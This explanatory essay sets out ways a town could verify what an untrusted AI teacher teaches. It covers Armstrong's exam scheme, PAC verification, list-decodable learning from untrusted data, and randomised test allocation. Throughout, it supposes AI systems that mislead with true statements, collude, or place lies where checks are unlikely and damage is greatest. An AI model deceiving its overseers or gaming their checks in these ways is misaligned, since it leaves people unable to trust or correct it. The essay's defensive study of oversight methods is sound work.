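Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, proposed an exam that a teacher can't prepare for question by question. His essay *True understanding comes from passing exams* starts from the problem that an AI can mislead people with true statements. It might correctly predict that a strategy will reduce cancer and leave out that this is because everyone will be dead. Armstrong's remedy is to judge the AI by whether the person it taught can answer new questions. The scheme uses two AI systems, a teacher and an explainer:

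1. The teacher and the explainer start with the same beliefs about the subject.
2. Someone sets a huge number of yes-or-no questions, choosing ones that seem about equally likely to go either way on those beliefs. For every question, the set also contains its opposite.
3. The teacher receives new evidence and teaches the pupil what follows from it.
4. A random draw picks one question.
5. The explainer, which hasn't seen the new evidence, puts the question into words the pupil can understand.
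6. The pupil answers, and both systems earn a reward if the answer is right.

The set of questions is too large for the teacher to drill the pupil in a list of answers. Suppose each question is whether a test bar will swell beyond a certain limit. With 20 kinds of stone, 10 cements, 12 amounts of water, 15 kinds of weather and 10 ages, there are 360,000 questions, so a pupil who does well must have learned something more general. The exam is still quick because the pupil has to answer only one. If the set includes every question's opposite, a pupil who always answers "no" will be right half the time.

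The exam includes an explainer because some questions may be too technical for the pupil. The explainer must not have access to the answer, because it could then give the pupil hints. It also receives no messages from the pupil, since these might reveal what the teacher taught and let it work out the answer. To save time, the exam takes place only occasionally. It comes without warning, so the teacher has to prepare the pupil properly every time.

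One random question is enough to give a teacher an incentive, but the town learns very little about a pupil from it. The town could ask 20 pupils a different random question each. If they were all guessing, together they would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time.

Readers of Armstrong's essay objected that if the questions cover the teacher's beliefs evenly, most of them may concern differences that people don't care about. A pupil could pass without knowing the one thing that matters, such as which stone cracks after ten years. A reply in the discussion agrees and suggests adding an AI that is rewarded for finding questions the teacher can answer and the pupil can't. That would push the exam towards gaps in the teaching. But, as the reply also notes, the questions should be hard without being impossible, and the proposed reward doesn't ensure this.

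Another reader doubted that the exam measures understanding, because a teacher might find a compressed code for the answers that a person could memorise. The response was that a person would have to use the code in their head, and understanding helps greatly with that. I find this fairly convincing for 360,000 questions about concrete, but less so if a simple rule of thumb gets most of them right.

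The source of the answers matters even more for the town. In Armstrong's scheme, they come from the teacher's own updated beliefs, because the aim is to pass those beliefs on accurately. If those beliefs leave out the alkali-silica reaction, the pupils can pass by learning the same mistake. The reward also doesn't deter a teacher that would rather mislead the town than earn it. The town should therefore take its answers from measured bars and old repair logs, and have its chemist and geologist write the questions. It can then mark far fewer than 360,000 questions, so it has to keep them secret and use each one only once.

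### Can the town check a rule without learning it first?

A verifier can sometimes check a rule with far fewer samples than it would need to work out the rule itself. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* under the name *PAC verification* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). An untrusted prover with plenty of data offers a rule, such as one for telling reactive stone from sound stone. A verifier with little data questions the prover, then either accepts a rule or rejects the exchange.

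The verifier compares the rule with the best one of its kind, such as the best rule that uses a single cut-off on a chemical test. It wants an error rate within a small margin ε of that best rule's. A verification method must have two properties, where δ is a small chance of going wrong:

- *Completeness:* if the prover is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier accepts a rule within ε of the best.
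- *Soundness:* whatever the prover does, and however much computing power it has, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier either rejects or ends up with a rule within ε of the best.

Checking is easy if a perfect rule exists. The verifier tries the offered rule on random stones and rejects it if it makes too many mistakes. A more complicated rule takes more stones to learn but no more to check. The number needed for checking depends on how small an error rate the town wants.

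Checking is harder when even the best rule makes mistakes. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of someone selling an AI model for $1,000,000. The model scores 80 percent on the buyer's own test, but the buyer can't tell from the test whether 80 percent is good, because another model of the same kind might score 95.

A prover can sometimes show a limit on how much better another rule could be. Suppose the teacher's rule rejects stone that scores above 40 on a chemical test, and it misjudges 12 percent of the local stone. Half of the misjudged stone scores below 40 and cracks anyway, and half scores above 40 and is sound. A lower cut-off would catch some of the cracking stone but still reject all the sound stone above 40. A higher cut-off would save some of the sound stone but still pass all the cracking stone below 40. So every cut-off misjudges at least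 6 percent of the stone, and the teacher's rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best cut-off. The town can confirm the two 6 percent figures with a modest random sample.

Checking takes far fewer samples than learning when a rule has many parts. Suppose a rule has d cut-offs, one for each of d kinds of stone. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed to learn such a rule grows roughly in proportion to d, while the number needed to check that it has at most about twice the error of the best such rule grows roughly in proportion to √d. With 10,000 kinds of stone, √d is 100, but these are growth rates, and the actual numbers of samples would be larger.

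The verifier needs fewer samples because it checks the prover's whole table of frequencies at once. Suppose the teacher claims that the town's stone is spread evenly over 10,000 kinds. A random sample of 1,000 stones should then contain about 50 matching pairs. If half of those kinds never occur and the rest are equally common, the sample should contain about 100. The town can catch the false claim even though it has seen at most 1,000 of the 10,000 claimed kinds.

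Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that the saving can't be greater than this, because the verifier needs at least on the order of √d samples for every class of rules, where d is now a general measure of how flexible the rules are. They also removed the "twice as bad" allowance from the guarantee for rules that mark out d ranges on a scale. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, extended such checks to rules that mark out boxes using several measurements at once, but proved a much smaller saving for them.

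For some classes of rules, checking is as hard as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed one. In the quarry version, every kind of stone is reactive, but each rule has to pass exactly half of the kinds as sound. The best rule therefore passes the half that turns up least often. To tell whether the teacher has offered that rule, the town has to find out which kinds are rare, and this takes about as many samples as learning the rule would. The example is artificial, and the proof requires the verifier to end up with a rule from the class. But it rules out any general guarantee that checking takes fewer samples than learning, and nobody has worked out whether a course on concrete resembles this case or one where checking is easier.

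A verifier can also test an untrusted prover's answers by hiding questions it can already answer among those it can't. Goldwasser and colleagues used this trick, and *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. If the verifier already knows the answer to one of 50 questions, a prover that lies about one of them has a 2 percent chance of being caught. If the prover does this in 150 such rounds, its chance of never being caught is about 5 percent. For certain rules that depend on only a few features, the number of samples Gur's verifier needs doesn't grow with the number of other features recorded.

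The trick works only if the prover can't tell the known question from the rest. The town could take known cases from an old repair log, but it would have to remove dates, place names and anything else that marks them as old. It should also make up some of its other questions in the same style.

All these guarantees apply to average error on the kind of cases the verifier samples. A rule with an error rate within 1 percentage point of the best rule's might make all its extra mistakes on the stone for the bridge.

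### A few good measurements among many doubtful ones

The town may be able to use a lot of untrustworthy data if it also has a few measurements of its own. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies data sets in which a fraction α of the points is real and the rest could be anything, including fakes made to hide the truth.

If half or more of the points may be fake, no method can always find the right answer, because the fakes could look just like real data centred on a different value. But a program can often produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is roughly right. Fakes that resemble the real data can shift the result only slightly, and those that would shift it a long way look different enough for the program to separate them into their own cluster.

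Suppose five AI systems each give the town 100 swelling measurements that supposedly come from old records, and only one system is honest. The measurements might form five clusters, each with a different average. The town then measures a few bars itself and keeps the average that matches its results. According to Charikar and colleagues, the number of verified points needed to choose among m candidates grows only as the logarithm of m. If each measurement eliminated half of the remaining candidates, ten measurements would be enough to choose among 1,000.

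The result may be imprecise. The possible error grows roughly as 1/√α, so it becomes about ten times as large when the real share of the data falls by a factor of 100. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only low-accuracy lists, so the final answer was inaccurate even when verified data was used to choose it from the list. The verified points must also be about the same thing as the rest of the data, so 28-day strength readings can't show which claim about 20-year swelling is true.

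Charikar and colleagues also point out that untrusted data can't reduce the need for trusted data unless one assumes something about it, for example, that a fair share of it is real. If one party may control all five systems, the town can't safely assume that. If none of the systems provides any record of slow cracking, the correct answer won't be on the list.

### Can an untrusted AI help to check each new case?

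Testing can be enough in theory, under assumptions that the town probably can't meet. Suppose the town has a slow but reliable way to find out whether a mix will crack, and wants a quick rule that gives the same answers, which is a form of distillation. An untrusted AI supplies the rule. The town can test it against the slow method before building starts, but not after.

Suppose the correct rule is simple enough to specify with 100 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules. The town finds the true answer for 7,400 random mixes and discards every rule that gets any of them wrong. With more than 99 percent probability, every remaining rule is wrong about at most 1 percent of all mixes. In that case, for at least 98 percent of mixes, most of the remaining rules give the right answer.

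The town can't list the remaining rules, but a very powerful AI could count them and prove the count in an interactive proof, much as a single prover can for PSPACE problems. When the pupils want to use a new mix, they ask the AI to prove how many of the remaining rules agree with the quick rule. If most disagree, or the AI fails to prove its answer, the pupils don't use the mix. If chance decides which mix would be disastrous, they get a warning at least 98 percent of the time when the quick rule is wrong about it. This holds even if the AI knew which mix it was and deliberately put its error there.

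The method's main weakness is that it requires the disastrous mix to be chosen at random. A teacher that could choose the mix would look for one of the few that most of the remaining rules also get wrong. The method also covers only one disastrous case, though extending it to several may be easy. The town has to keep consulting the untrusted AI for as long as it builds, and the AI has to do an enormous amount of computing. The town also needs the 7,400 true answers. For slow cracking, it would have to wait years for them, and by then it would have learned a great deal about gravel without the AI.

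### Where should the town spend its tests?

The town can't reproduce the proofs, but it can take the precautions that make them work. It should choose its tests at random after the lessons are printed, and the chemist should keep the choice secret from the teacher and the pupils. Pupils who know the next test is on strength will practise strength, and one of them may tell the teacher.

Tests that are completely random would waste what the town learned by comparing models. In the earlier example of a 1,000-claim course, the 288 claims on which three models disagreed contained 132 errors, and the 712 on which they agreed contained 68. Suppose the town can afford 200 tests:

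| How the town spends 200 tests | Errors it should expect to find |
|---|---|
| at random over the whole course | 40 |
| all on claims where the models disagree | 92 |
| 140 where they disagree, 60 at random where they agree | 70 |

Putting every test into the disagreements finds the most errors, but it can never find an error that all the models share. The 60 tests on agreed claims would find only about six errors, but those would warn the town that the models' agreement is unreliable. If all 60 passed, the town could put an upper bound of about 35 on the number of false claims among the 712. It could do this even if the models were colluding, as long as they couldn't foresee the draw and the tests could detect the errors. (An auditor's verdicts can make such a sample go further, within the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved.)

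The town should also consider how much harm each possible mistake would do. If it thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the claim about gravel is wrong, and a mistake would waste 100 weeks of work, the expected loss is two weeks. A 30 percent chance of wasting a weekend on a bad garden path matters much less. These percentages are reasonable only for honest errors, because a deceptive teacher would be most likely to lie where the damage is greatest.

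The town should choose at random which claim to test, favoring claims where a lie would waste more time, because the teacher can foresee a fixed choice. Suppose the town can test one of three claims, and a lie would waste 100 weeks if it concerned the bridge, 20 if it concerned a floor and 10 if it concerned a path. If the town always tests the bridge claim, the teacher can lie about the floor and waste 20 weeks. If the town picks among the three with equal chances, a lie about the bridge goes untested two times in three and wastes 67 weeks on average. The best plan is to test the bridge claim five times in six and the floor claim one time in six. A lie about either then wastes about 17 weeks on average, and a lie about the path, which is never tested, wastes ten.

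This calculation assumes that a test always exposes a lie, but quick tests for slow cracking don't always do so. The town's outdoor blocks should therefore include every kind of gravel it plans to use, and it should draw lots only for the tests that give a quick answer.
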